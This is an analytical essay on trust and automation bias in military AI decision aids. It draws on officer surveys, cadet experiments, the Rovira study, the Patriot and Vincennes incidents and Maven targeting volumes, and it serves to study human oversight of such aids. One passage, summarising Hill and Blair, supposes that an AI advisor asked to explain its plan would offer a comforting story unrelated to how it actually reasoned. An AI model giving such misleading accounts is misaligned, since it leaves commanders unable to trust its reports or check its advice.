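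People have died both because crews trusted automated systems too little and because they trusted them too much. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output. In 2003 two accidents with US Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to errors in the automated identification and partly to the organisation's habit of defaulting to automated settings. Distrust can also be justified. When Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983, he knew that the warning system was new and untested, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

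### What war college officers said they would trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future US generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that differ in several features at once and researchers work out from the ratings how much each feature matters. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, each rating nine randomly generated descriptions of a new military technology that used AI, for more than 800 ratings in total.

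The descriptions differed in nine features: platform (ground, air or space), purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, number of civilian casualties, number of friendly soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

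| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| From fewest to most civilian casualties | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian casualties lowered officers' trust by more than a full step, while every other change in the table moved it by less than half a step. The platform and the other adopters made no clear difference. Officers trusted a technology more when people and software shared control than when people operated it entirely by hand. An AI advisor is closest to the shared control they preferred, because it recommends and a person decides.

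The officers seem to have had fairly settled views. When Lushenko showed them the same description before and after the nine tasks, their answers agreed 87% of the time. But he had told them how precise the technology was and how many people it would kill, which a duty officer doesn't know when a recommendation appears on her screen. Some of the ratings may also reflect approval of the result more than confidence in the machine. Few officers would say they trust a system that kills many civilians, even if it reliably does what its operators expect.

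International rules raised the officers' trust almost as much as maximum precision did, although a treaty doesn't make a detector better at telling a lorry from a launcher. The officers may have assumed that a regulated system had passed stricter tests. One of them said international oversight was important for ensuring compliance with international law, which is a good reason to want oversight but little evidence that a system is accurate.

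Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about US Army forces adopting a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary, with possible purposes that included strikes and relaying communications. None of the questions were about software that advises on escalation. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko described the same survey as one about working with AI on the battlefield. He argues that the attitudes probably carry over between levels of war because senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy, but he suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

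Precision was among the features that raised trust most, but testers can hardly measure it for predictions of how a neighbouring government will react, and that difference would matter a good deal in such a survey.

The sample is also small, and Lushenko warns against generalising from it to the whole military. In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccuracy, particularly if a technology contributed a lot to the mission. Officers of the cadets' generation are more likely than senior officers to be at the screen in a battery.

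### Supporting a system without trusting it

In another survey at the two colleges, also from October 2023, Lushenko asked about trust and support separately. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) sorts AI-enabled warfare into four types by the level of decision and who supervises.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
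| Strategic decisions | Mosaic warfare | Singleton, or "AI-general", warfare |

Centaur and minotaur warfare are named after Greek monsters. A centaur has a human upper body and a horse's lower body, so in centaur warfare humans direct machines. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, so in minotaur warfare machines direct soldiers in combat. An AI advisor at a gun battery belongs to centaur warfare, while one that helps a national headquarters choose a strategy belongs to mosaic warfare. A battery's advisor that also gives political warnings would combine centaur and mosaic warfare, and none of the officers read about that combination.

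Each officer read about one of the four types or a baseline description that specified neither the level nor the oversight. Officers trusted singleton warfare 18.8% less than the baseline and supported it 18.3% less. They trusted mosaic warfare 10.5% less than the baseline, even though people stayed in charge. But they supported minotaur warfare about 6.5% more than the baseline, and significantly more than they trusted it.

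Lushenko suggests that officers expect such systems to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, and that they may feel obliged to accept a form of warfare they don't prefer. Fear of falling behind may also contribute to their support, although officers with that fear also reported more trust. An officer could reasonably want the army to buy an advisor they distrust, so that units can improve it or because an opponent has one.

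The gap appeared mainly with machines that supervise people, so it doesn't prove that officers feel the same about advisors, but it does mean that an army can't infer trust in a system from enthusiasm for buying one. If a brigade asks for an advisor that its officers distrust, they may check every recommendation by hand and lose the time it was supposed to save. Or they may follow it because their superiors chose it. Officers would then report low trust in a survey even though their battery relied on the software completely.

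### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues measured how people responded to advice. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

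Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden. After most first answers, they saw a recommendation that the survey attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. They were told that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or that it was still undergoing it. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

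Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice, because participants could check the aircraft in those rounds against the guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
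| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets therefore showed less than half as much automation bias as the public. The percentages in the second row look low because their denominator is every round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and automation bias could not occur. The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between participants, such as age, sex and practice-round score. It is a better guide to how often a cadet would follow a bad recommendation (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%).

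The aversion figures, which hardly differ between the groups, are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues count a participant as averse if the algorithm was right and the participant did not switch. But a cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly has no reason to switch when the algorithm agrees. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in about 44% of all rounds. At that rate, it would have advised in roughly 520 of the easier rounds, very close to the 516 in the table, so the count appears to include rounds in which cadet and algorithm agreed from the start.

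Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, but the published counts are not enough to establish this. As a rough estimate, if the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds and 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice, then about 199 of the 229 "averse" cases were simple agreement. The cadets would then have rejected the advice in about 30 of 59 real disagreements, or half. If 85% of their first answers were right, they would have rejected it in only about a quarter of real disagreements.

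Stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on an index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but switched far less often. Neither this index nor the participants' background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. A commander who used a questionnaire to find the officers most likely to defer to the software could easily pick the wrong ones.

### What the cadets' results leave open

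The experiment doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this, though they consider training a likely reason. Cadets are a selected group, more of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. If knowledge of AI protected them from errors, one might expect participants who knew more to make fewer, but the adjusted comparison found no such pattern. A better test would randomly assign half of a class to take the AI course before the experiment and the other half to take it afterwards.

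The two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the public classified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

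The experiment also differed greatly from a night in a command post. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes at a computer, they were not tired or under fire, and their mistakes killed nobody. They saw one recommendation at a time, whereas an article in War Room (2026) predicted that people in much faster systems will bundle decisions together and defer too much to AI. Because participants always answered before seeing a recommendation, the experiment also could not detect errors of omission, such as missing a hostile aircraft because the software raised no alert.

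### A little knowledge of AI

The public's answers came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, in which Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their use of its advice. They combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people switched answers after getting an algorithm's advice. The rate was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those in the middle, and 16% among those with the most.

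Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, novices avoid the algorithm, people who know a little rely on it too much, and experts judge it more evenly. Giving every officer in an army a one-hour briefing on AI might therefore increase automation bias.

The curve has limits as evidence. It shows how often people switched, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Only 25 of about 9,000 people were at the expert end, meaning they answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also compared different people at one time and did not teach anyone about AI, so they can't show that an officer who takes a course will move along the curve. They did find that, among people with low confidence in their own ability, the share who used the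 algorithm well rose with background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

People's skill at the task also mattered. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. This is sensible if people know how good they are. But a duty officer who overrates her skill at identifying vehicles will reject good advice, however much she knows about AI. Training should therefore show her how often she is right without the advisor, under the conditions in which she will use it.

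### Explanations and displayed confidence

Developers often try to build trust by having the software explain its advice. An explanation can help if it gives the officer something to check. For example, if the software recommends battery B because battery A has no suitable ammunition, she can call battery A to confirm. An explanation such as "the model weighed 40 factors" may sound impressive, but it gives her nothing she can check.

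A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs that best counter automation bias encourage users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model adds another danger because it can write a fluent justification for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one.

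A tester can find out whether explanations help by giving officers a mixture of good and bad recommendations. Suppose 80 of 100 are good. Without explanations, the officers accept 60 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. With explanations, they accept 72 good ones and 16 bad ones. They agree with the advisor more often, and would probably report higher trust in a survey. But they accept 80% of the bad advice instead of 40%, so they are worse at telling bad advice from good. Whether accepting 12 more good recommendations is worth accepting 8 more bad ones depends on how much harm a mistake does. The battery may accept the trade if a bad recommendation only means sending a slower gun, but not if it means a family's car is identified as a launcher.

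Displayed confidence can mislead in the same way. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the survey described the source as extensively tested. This was reasonable given what they knew, but the advice was right about half the time under either description, so the wording was no guide to its accuracy. A similar description of a real advisor can change what officers do without any improvement in the software.

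The line should therefore come from test results for the conditions at hand. An officer learns more from "In tests on farmland by day, 82 of 100 identifications like this were correct" than from "extensively tested" or an unexplained "95%". Horowitz and Kahn found that the description of testing made less difference to people with little general trust in AI. Such an officer may give even well-supported figures little weight until she has seen the advisor work.

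### Practice with known errors

Officers learn very little about a good advisor's mistakes from ordinary use. If it fails once in 100 recommendations, an officer who sees 40 of them in an exercise has about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of seeing no failures, and she may go to war believing that it doesn't make any mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Officers therefore need more deliberate practice with errors when the software is better.

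A trainer can plant errors in the advisor's recommendations and record which ones the officers catch. The errors should resemble those that testers have found, such as an infrared-guided weapon recommended despite cloud, or a chat message counted as a second sensor. Afterwards the trainer shows the officers every planted error and the information that would have revealed it. Otherwise they may learn only that the advisor is sometimes wrong, and not when to double-check it.

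Too many planted errors could make officers trust the advisor too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. If a trainer makes 20 of 100 recommendations wrong, officers may expect the same error rate in the field, even if the real rate is 1%. The trainer should tell them at the end how many errors she added and how often the advisor fails in tests. It would also help to include cases where the advisor is right and most officers are wrong, since people who practise only on its errors may conclude that they should always overrule it.

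Neither experiment tested this kind of training. In the practice rounds, participants got feedback on how well they had identified the aircraft themselves, but not on how reliable the advisor was. An army could adapt the aircraft task quite cheaply to test this training. One group would get feedback on the advisor's mistakes, another would get only a lecture, and both would be tested a month later on new aircraft.

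### The limits of a track record

Showing officers the advisor's track record lets them learn from more cases than they could see themselves. The record might show how often the advisor has been right about vehicles in towns at night and when the current version was installed. Reliabilism is the view that such a record can justify trust. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) accepts this view for classifiers because people can check the sensor data to see whether the object was a tank.

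Pfaff argues that a record helps least when the advisor produces plans, predictions or judgments of what the enemy intends, since a plan's outcome doesn't show whether it was the best available. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which may have no clear answer. Identifying the truck beside the farmhouse is a puzzle, while working out what its commander is trying to achieve is closer to a mystery.

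Where there is no usable record, officers tend to judge advice by how well it agrees with their experience. Pfaff warns that this can reinforce their biases. An officer who expects an attack from the north will be convinced by a forecast of one, and may dismiss a correct warning of an attack from the south.

His remedy is to evaluate the people, software and data together by how well they fit their situation. He asks whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations, and improves with feedback. In his opening example, software detects that armoured vehicles are oddly spread out. Soldiers suspect a feint or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, so they search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. The advisor has been useful even if nobody can give it an accuracy score. But fit is harder to measure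 than the share of tanks a detector gets right, and a staff can find a wrong explanation plausible and easy to understand. Testers would still have to check whether crews that work this way recognise more feints than crews that don't.

### Good advice that nobody can explain

In 1863, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant decided to leave his supply lines behind and march his army deep into enemy territory to attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) uses this story to argue that software will one day give commanders plans that seem just as wrong and may be just as good.

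Hill and Blair reason that software can search far more possibilities than a person and can learn by playing against itself, without human habits. The more original its plan is, the less it will resemble anything a commander knows and the harder it will be to understand. Their best-known example is the 37th move in a game that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. If the software has to explain its plan, they expect it to produce a comforting story that may have little to do with how it calculated the plan. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. So a commander who insists on a true explanation would have to reject the best plans.

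They propose relying on tested performance instead. Sherman followed Grant because he knew and trusted him, and people already depend on many devices whose workings they can't explain. The argument is sound to the extent that an officer can reasonably use a detector that has identified thousands of vehicles correctly in similar conditions, even if nobody can say how its neural network recognised each one.

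The examples make this argument look stronger than it is for military plans. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could play any number of games, whereas a campaign happens once. Vicksburg is also famous because Grant won. Other baffling plans failed, and a commander can't know in advance which kind the advisor has proposed. Sherman also understood Grant's plan and objected to the risk. An advisor can likewise state a plan's route, supplies and assumptions, and officers can check those even if they can't follow how the software arrived at the plan.

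Hill and Blair propose two checks that would work at machine speed. Several independently developed systems would analyse the same problem, and a recommendation would go forward if they agreed, much as artillery crews compare independently calculated firing data. If the systems disagreed, people would investigate. The artillery comparison suits problems that have a right answer, such as where a shell will land. But when systems recommend plans, two that were trained on the same histories may make the same mistake.

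Requiring agreement could also filter out the originality that Hill and Blair want to keep. If three independent systems each have a one-in-five chance of finding a brilliant plan, all three will find it less than 1% of the time. When any of them finds it, usually only one will, and the disagreement will go to a person who, by Hill and Blair's argument, can't understand the plan.

The other systems could instead look for flaws in the plan. Suppose that only 10 of 100 baffling plans are brilliant, and that a second system approves 90% of the brilliant ones and 20% of the rest. It would approve 27 plans, 9 of them brilliant. The commander's odds would rise from one in ten to one in three, but most approved plans would still be mistakes. She could improve her odds further by testing the plan in a wargame against people who want it to fail, if there is time.

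Hill and Blair are writing about operational and strategic command, and a gun battery rarely needs a plan like Grant's. If the advisor recommends a battery that seems too far away, the duty officer can check its range, ammunition and response time, then use it without knowing how the software chose it. But if the advisor recommends holding fire because the neighbouring government is about to fall, she can't check that claim from her post, and the advisor is unlikely to have a record of such predictions that would justify trusting it.

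## Deciding under time pressure with a recommendation on the screen

The duty officer needs a minute or two to call another battery and confirm its ammunition, if the radio works. When a patrol under attack needs an answer in thirty seconds, she doesn't have time to call. She will probably glance at the recommendation, check whether anything looks odd, and approve it.

People in a hurry look at fewer of the images, reports and readings behind the advice. They also tend to anchor on the first option they see and adjust it slightly instead of thinking afresh. If the screen proposes battery B, the officer asks whether B is good enough. Without that proposal, she would have asked who could help and might have thought of the mortar section.

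Automation bias can lead an officer to fire at a grain lorry that the advisor has labelled a rocket launcher, which is an error of commission, or to miss a real launcher that the advisor has not labelled, which is an error of omission. Some officers who make errors of commission never open the drone image that contradicts the advice. Others open it, notice that the vehicle has no launch tubes, and explain the discrepancy away, and still others look at the image without taking it in. Software that makes officers open the image before approving a strike would help only those who would otherwise skip it.

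People are more likely to miss changes on a busy screen. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites a test in which an icon on a military map display sometimes changed position, as it would if an enemy unit moved. People noticed 79% of these changes, but only 37% when a distraction, such as a window closing, happened at the same time. An advisor that keeps opening and closing windows to show its recommendations could cause the same problem.

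Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend not to look for contradictory information once they accept a computer's solution as correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. She would give software the monotonous tasks and keep people active in the decision.

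Engineers often describe levels of automation with Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies to air defence. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. If the operator is too busy to answer, the weapon fires at level 6 but not at level 5. An AI advisor can go no higher than level 5, because above that the operator no longer keeps the decision.

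### The Rovira experiment

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman published the best-known experiment on this question in 2007. Their 18 participants worked on a simulated link between sensors and shooters, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it, while a separate window handled communications.

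They did this with four kinds of aid:

| Aid | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Information automation | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with distances and other facts |
| Low decision automation | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When they were right, they made participants more accurate. Recommendations helped more than information did, and recommending the single best pairing helped most. Reliable recommendations also made decisions significantly faster, which is the main reason an army would want them.

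When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation. With information automation, it did not fall sharply at 80% reliability, but at 60%, according to the original paper, wrong information also reduced accuracy. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more at 80% reliability than at 60%, because participants who rarely saw an error had less reason to look for one.

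Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to who evaluates the options. A participant with a list of distances has to compare them herself to choose the best pairing, so she may notice that one distance makes no sense. With a ranking, the software has already made the comparison, and the display can hide the data behind it. She may also stop thinking of options that the software left out. In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that imperfect advice harmed participants' performance more when it recommended an identification than when it only reported a target's status.

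Average scores can hide the damage done by wrong recommendations, as an invented example shows. Suppose officers with a recommendation choose correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. With only information, they choose correctly 88% of the time when the information is right and 75% when it is wrong. If both aids are right in 80 of 100 cases, the officers make 84 correct decisions with the recommendation and about 85 with the information. The totals are nearly equal, but with recommendations the officers make 12 of their 16 mistakes by following bad advice, and an enemy who learned how to cause bad advice could produce many more such mistakes.

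With these numbers, recommendations lead to more correct decisions on average once their reliability passes about 83%. At 95%, they lead to 92 correct decisions, against 87 with information alone. The experiment shows that an advisor with fairly good but imperfect reliability can do worse than a plain list, especially if its rare mistakes kill the wrong people, but it doesn't show that armies should never use recommendations.

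Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can highly automate the gathering and analysis of information, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can guarantee very high reliability. The results support the conclusion about information better than the one about decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy even when participants saw every possible pairing in ranked order, so showing an officer more options won't necessarily protect her from bad advice.

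The experiment also didn't compare a short time limit with a long one. It shows how much wrong recommendations hurt performance in a task where speed mattered. Other research suggests that haste makes the harm worse, but Rovira and her colleagues didn't measure by how much.

### Two advisors and thirty seconds per decision

A battery may have one advisor for identifying objects and another for choosing who should fire. If a strike goes badly, the officer has to work out which advisor was wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a similar problem with a naval game.

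Each player commanded five aircraft, which could defend the player's own carrier or attack the enemy's. A game lasted up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI advisor recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the game continued. Thirty video game players took part, and Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 of them.

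Both advisors gave imperfect advice. The defensive advisor tended to recommend sending several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored better when they sent them later and one after another. The offensive advisor favoured early attacks, but attack timing affected the score less. Players who lost should therefore have changed their defence first.

Many players kept the same defensive strategy after a bad game, and these players often switched from attacking early to attacking late. Players who kept their strategy after a good game made this switch much less often. After a loss, they were changing the decision that mattered less and keeping the defensive strategy that was the main cause. Parakh and Feigh suggest that the players associated losing with having too few aircraft in reserve, so they delayed the attack.

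Players also shifted towards defensive strategies more after losing by four or more points than after winning by four or more (p = 0.043). When Parakh and Feigh included narrower wins and losses, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.135).

The game can't show the effect of time pressure, because every player had the same 30 seconds. Parakh and Feigh blame the delay between a decision and its result, since players saw the final score only after seven rounds of linked choices. They also inferred the players' reasoning from their moves, but a player who attacked later may have understood the defensive mistake and just wanted to try something else.

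Officers in a battery may learn the wrong lesson from a real failure. Suppose a gun fires too late because the first advisor took two minutes to identify a vehicle. The officer blames the gun and starts overruling the second advisor, even though it had picked the best unit available. A trainer can correct this by rerunning the engagement in a simulator, changing only one decision each time. If choosing a different gun makes no difference but identifying the vehicle faster does, the officer can see that the identification caused the delay.

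### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced wrong identifications with very little time to check them. On 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem airbase in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The first landed safely. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* recounts that a Patriot battery shot down the second and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. FlightGlobal reports that a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the jet.

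The Tornado was descending towards the runway much more steeply than in a normal landing, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence. The Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed a missile was heading towards them and fired under the rules for self-defence.

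A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

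If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew. The wrong label put the Tornado in a category that requires one of the fastest responses, which took away the time in which someone might have found the mistake.

The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited heavy ballistic missile attacks. But in Iraq, few such missiles arrived, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within range of some 60 Patriot units. Under these conditions, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each aircraft could produce an accident, for the same reason that most of a detector's alerts are false when military objects are rare.

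Hawley and colleagues, writing for the Army Research Laboratory, point out that Patriot also successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode in both wars against Iraq, while its operators only monitored it. They attribute the attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks but still expect more automation, because threats approach too fast for people to manage alone. Operators now mostly supervise the system instead of working it themselves, and they can lose their skills and their sense of what is happening. Hawley and colleagues think the armed forces have not adapted training to this change.

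Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that training presents too many things at once, so that "all it trains you to do is just react". A crew that practises only saturation attacks gets very good at firing quickly but never practises holding fire when one odd track appears on a quiet night.

Neither the software nor the crew deserves all the blame. The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds no single cause for the loss of the Tornado, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes both accidents to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

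One part of that mix could be called "automation momentum." Once software has classified an object and started a sequence of steps, each person needs a reason to stop the sequence but no reason to let it continue. At a battery, the advisor labels a vehicle, an analyst passes it on, and the matching software proposes a gun. The officer then sees a request that the analyst and both programs have apparently approved, though perhaps only the advisor examined the vehicle. Testers could measure the effect by introducing contradictory information at different points in the sequence and recording how often the crew stops.

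### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Although the crew had correct data, they mistook the airliner for a fighter, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have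 played a major role.

Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion, which fits these findings only loosely. The recordings show that people misread or misreported correct readings, probably because they already expected an attack. They don't show the crew receiving correct advice and rejecting it. More trust in the machine might have saved the passengers, but only if someone had first read the altitude correctly and told the captain.

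In Rovira's terms, Aegis gave the crew information automation, and the information was right. Participants in a laboratory could use a list of distances to catch a mistake, but sailors in a gunfight failed to notice that the altitude was going up instead of down. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended looking into large displays that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Software can work this out from two altitude readings, and a captain can read the word "climbing" much faster than a column of figures.

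A general instruction to distrust the machine might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made things worse on the Vincennes. An instruction to trust it would have had the opposite effects. Both crews needed a quick way to check their belief about the aircraft against one independent fact, such as its climb or its expected route home.

### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

The Patriot and Vincennes crews each had to judge one aircraft. Newer software produces so many possible targets that a crew can run out of time even if none of them is urgent.

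Two figures from different settings give a sense of the problem. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the Maven Smart System can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. The cell matched the performance of a celebrated one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that was supported by more than 2,000 staff. Probasco also mentions 1,000 an hour, but as army leaders' goal for the number of decisions to choose or dismiss a target. Neither source describes 20 people receiving 1,000 recommendations in an hour.

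If they did, and all 20 spent the whole hour on review, they would have 72 seconds for each recommendation (20 × 3,600 / 1,000). Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, enough to open the image, look for a second source and consult the current no-strike list. Each person could do 12 checks an hour, so the cell could do 240, or 24% of the total. The other 760 would have to wait, or go ahead with less than a proper check. If they all waited, there would be a backlog of 2,280 after three hours, and clearing it would take the cell another nine and a half hours.

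Daily figures are less alarming. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and about 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, or about 208 an hour, a team with twenty people on duty at all times could check each target for five minutes, but would have almost no time for anything else. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Giving those targets the same check would take about 83 hours of work, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. An army that wants proper checks can therefore staff them on an ordinary day, but it has to plan for the peaks, when recommendations arrive together and everyone is busy with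 something else.

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. GZERO Media presents this as a sign that the ability to cross-check is eroding. This is one man's experience, with no count of errors, and every target he accepted may have been sound. But approving an unsound target would have looked the same in the log, so an army can't treat a log full of approvals as evidence that people checked anything.

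Review also tends to cover only what the software puts forward. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for future capabilities, describes a planned system that would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. If a cell spent all its time on that list, nobody would look at the 9,000 targets the software had dropped, and a missile launcher wrongly dropped might go unnoticed until it fired. Checking all 9,000 at five minutes each would take 750 hours of work, but checking a random 100 would take a little over eight. If none of the 100 was a serious omission, the cell could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the dropped targets, or 270, were serious omissions.

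### What each remedy costs

How a cell uses its limited checking time makes a large difference. Suppose again that 1,000 recommendations arrive in an hour and 50 are wrong. Suppose also that a 72-second look catches 30% of the wrong ones and a five-minute check catches 80%, though nobody has measured these rates. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation.

| What the cell does | Right recommendations that go ahead | Wrong ones that go ahead |
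|---|---|---|
| Looks at all 1,000 for 72 seconds each | 950 | 35 |
| Fully checks a random 240 and accepts the rest | 950 | About 40 |
| Fully checks the 240 riskiest, which include half the errors, and accepts the rest | 950 | 30 |
| Fully checks a random 240 and holds the rest | 228 | About 2 |

Holding the rest is the only option that prevents most of the mistakes, but it also delays 722 correct recommendations. The delay may do little harm if these concern parked trucks, but if some are requests from patrols under attack, friendly soldiers may die while their requests wait behind recommendations about trucks.

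Whether a check is worth the delay depends on a comparison that an officer can make roughly, even without exact figures. A check is worthwhile if

p × c × H > q × D

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *c* the chance that the check would catch the error, *H* the harm from acting on wrong advice, *q* the chance that waiting causes harm, and *D* the size of that harm. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of errors, the check prevents one bad strike in every 25. If both harms are equally bad, it is worthwhile as long as waiting causes harm less than 4% of the time. If a wrong strike would be five times as bad, the limit rises to 20%. Commanders can settle such comparisons in advance for common situations, which is easier than doing it during a fight.

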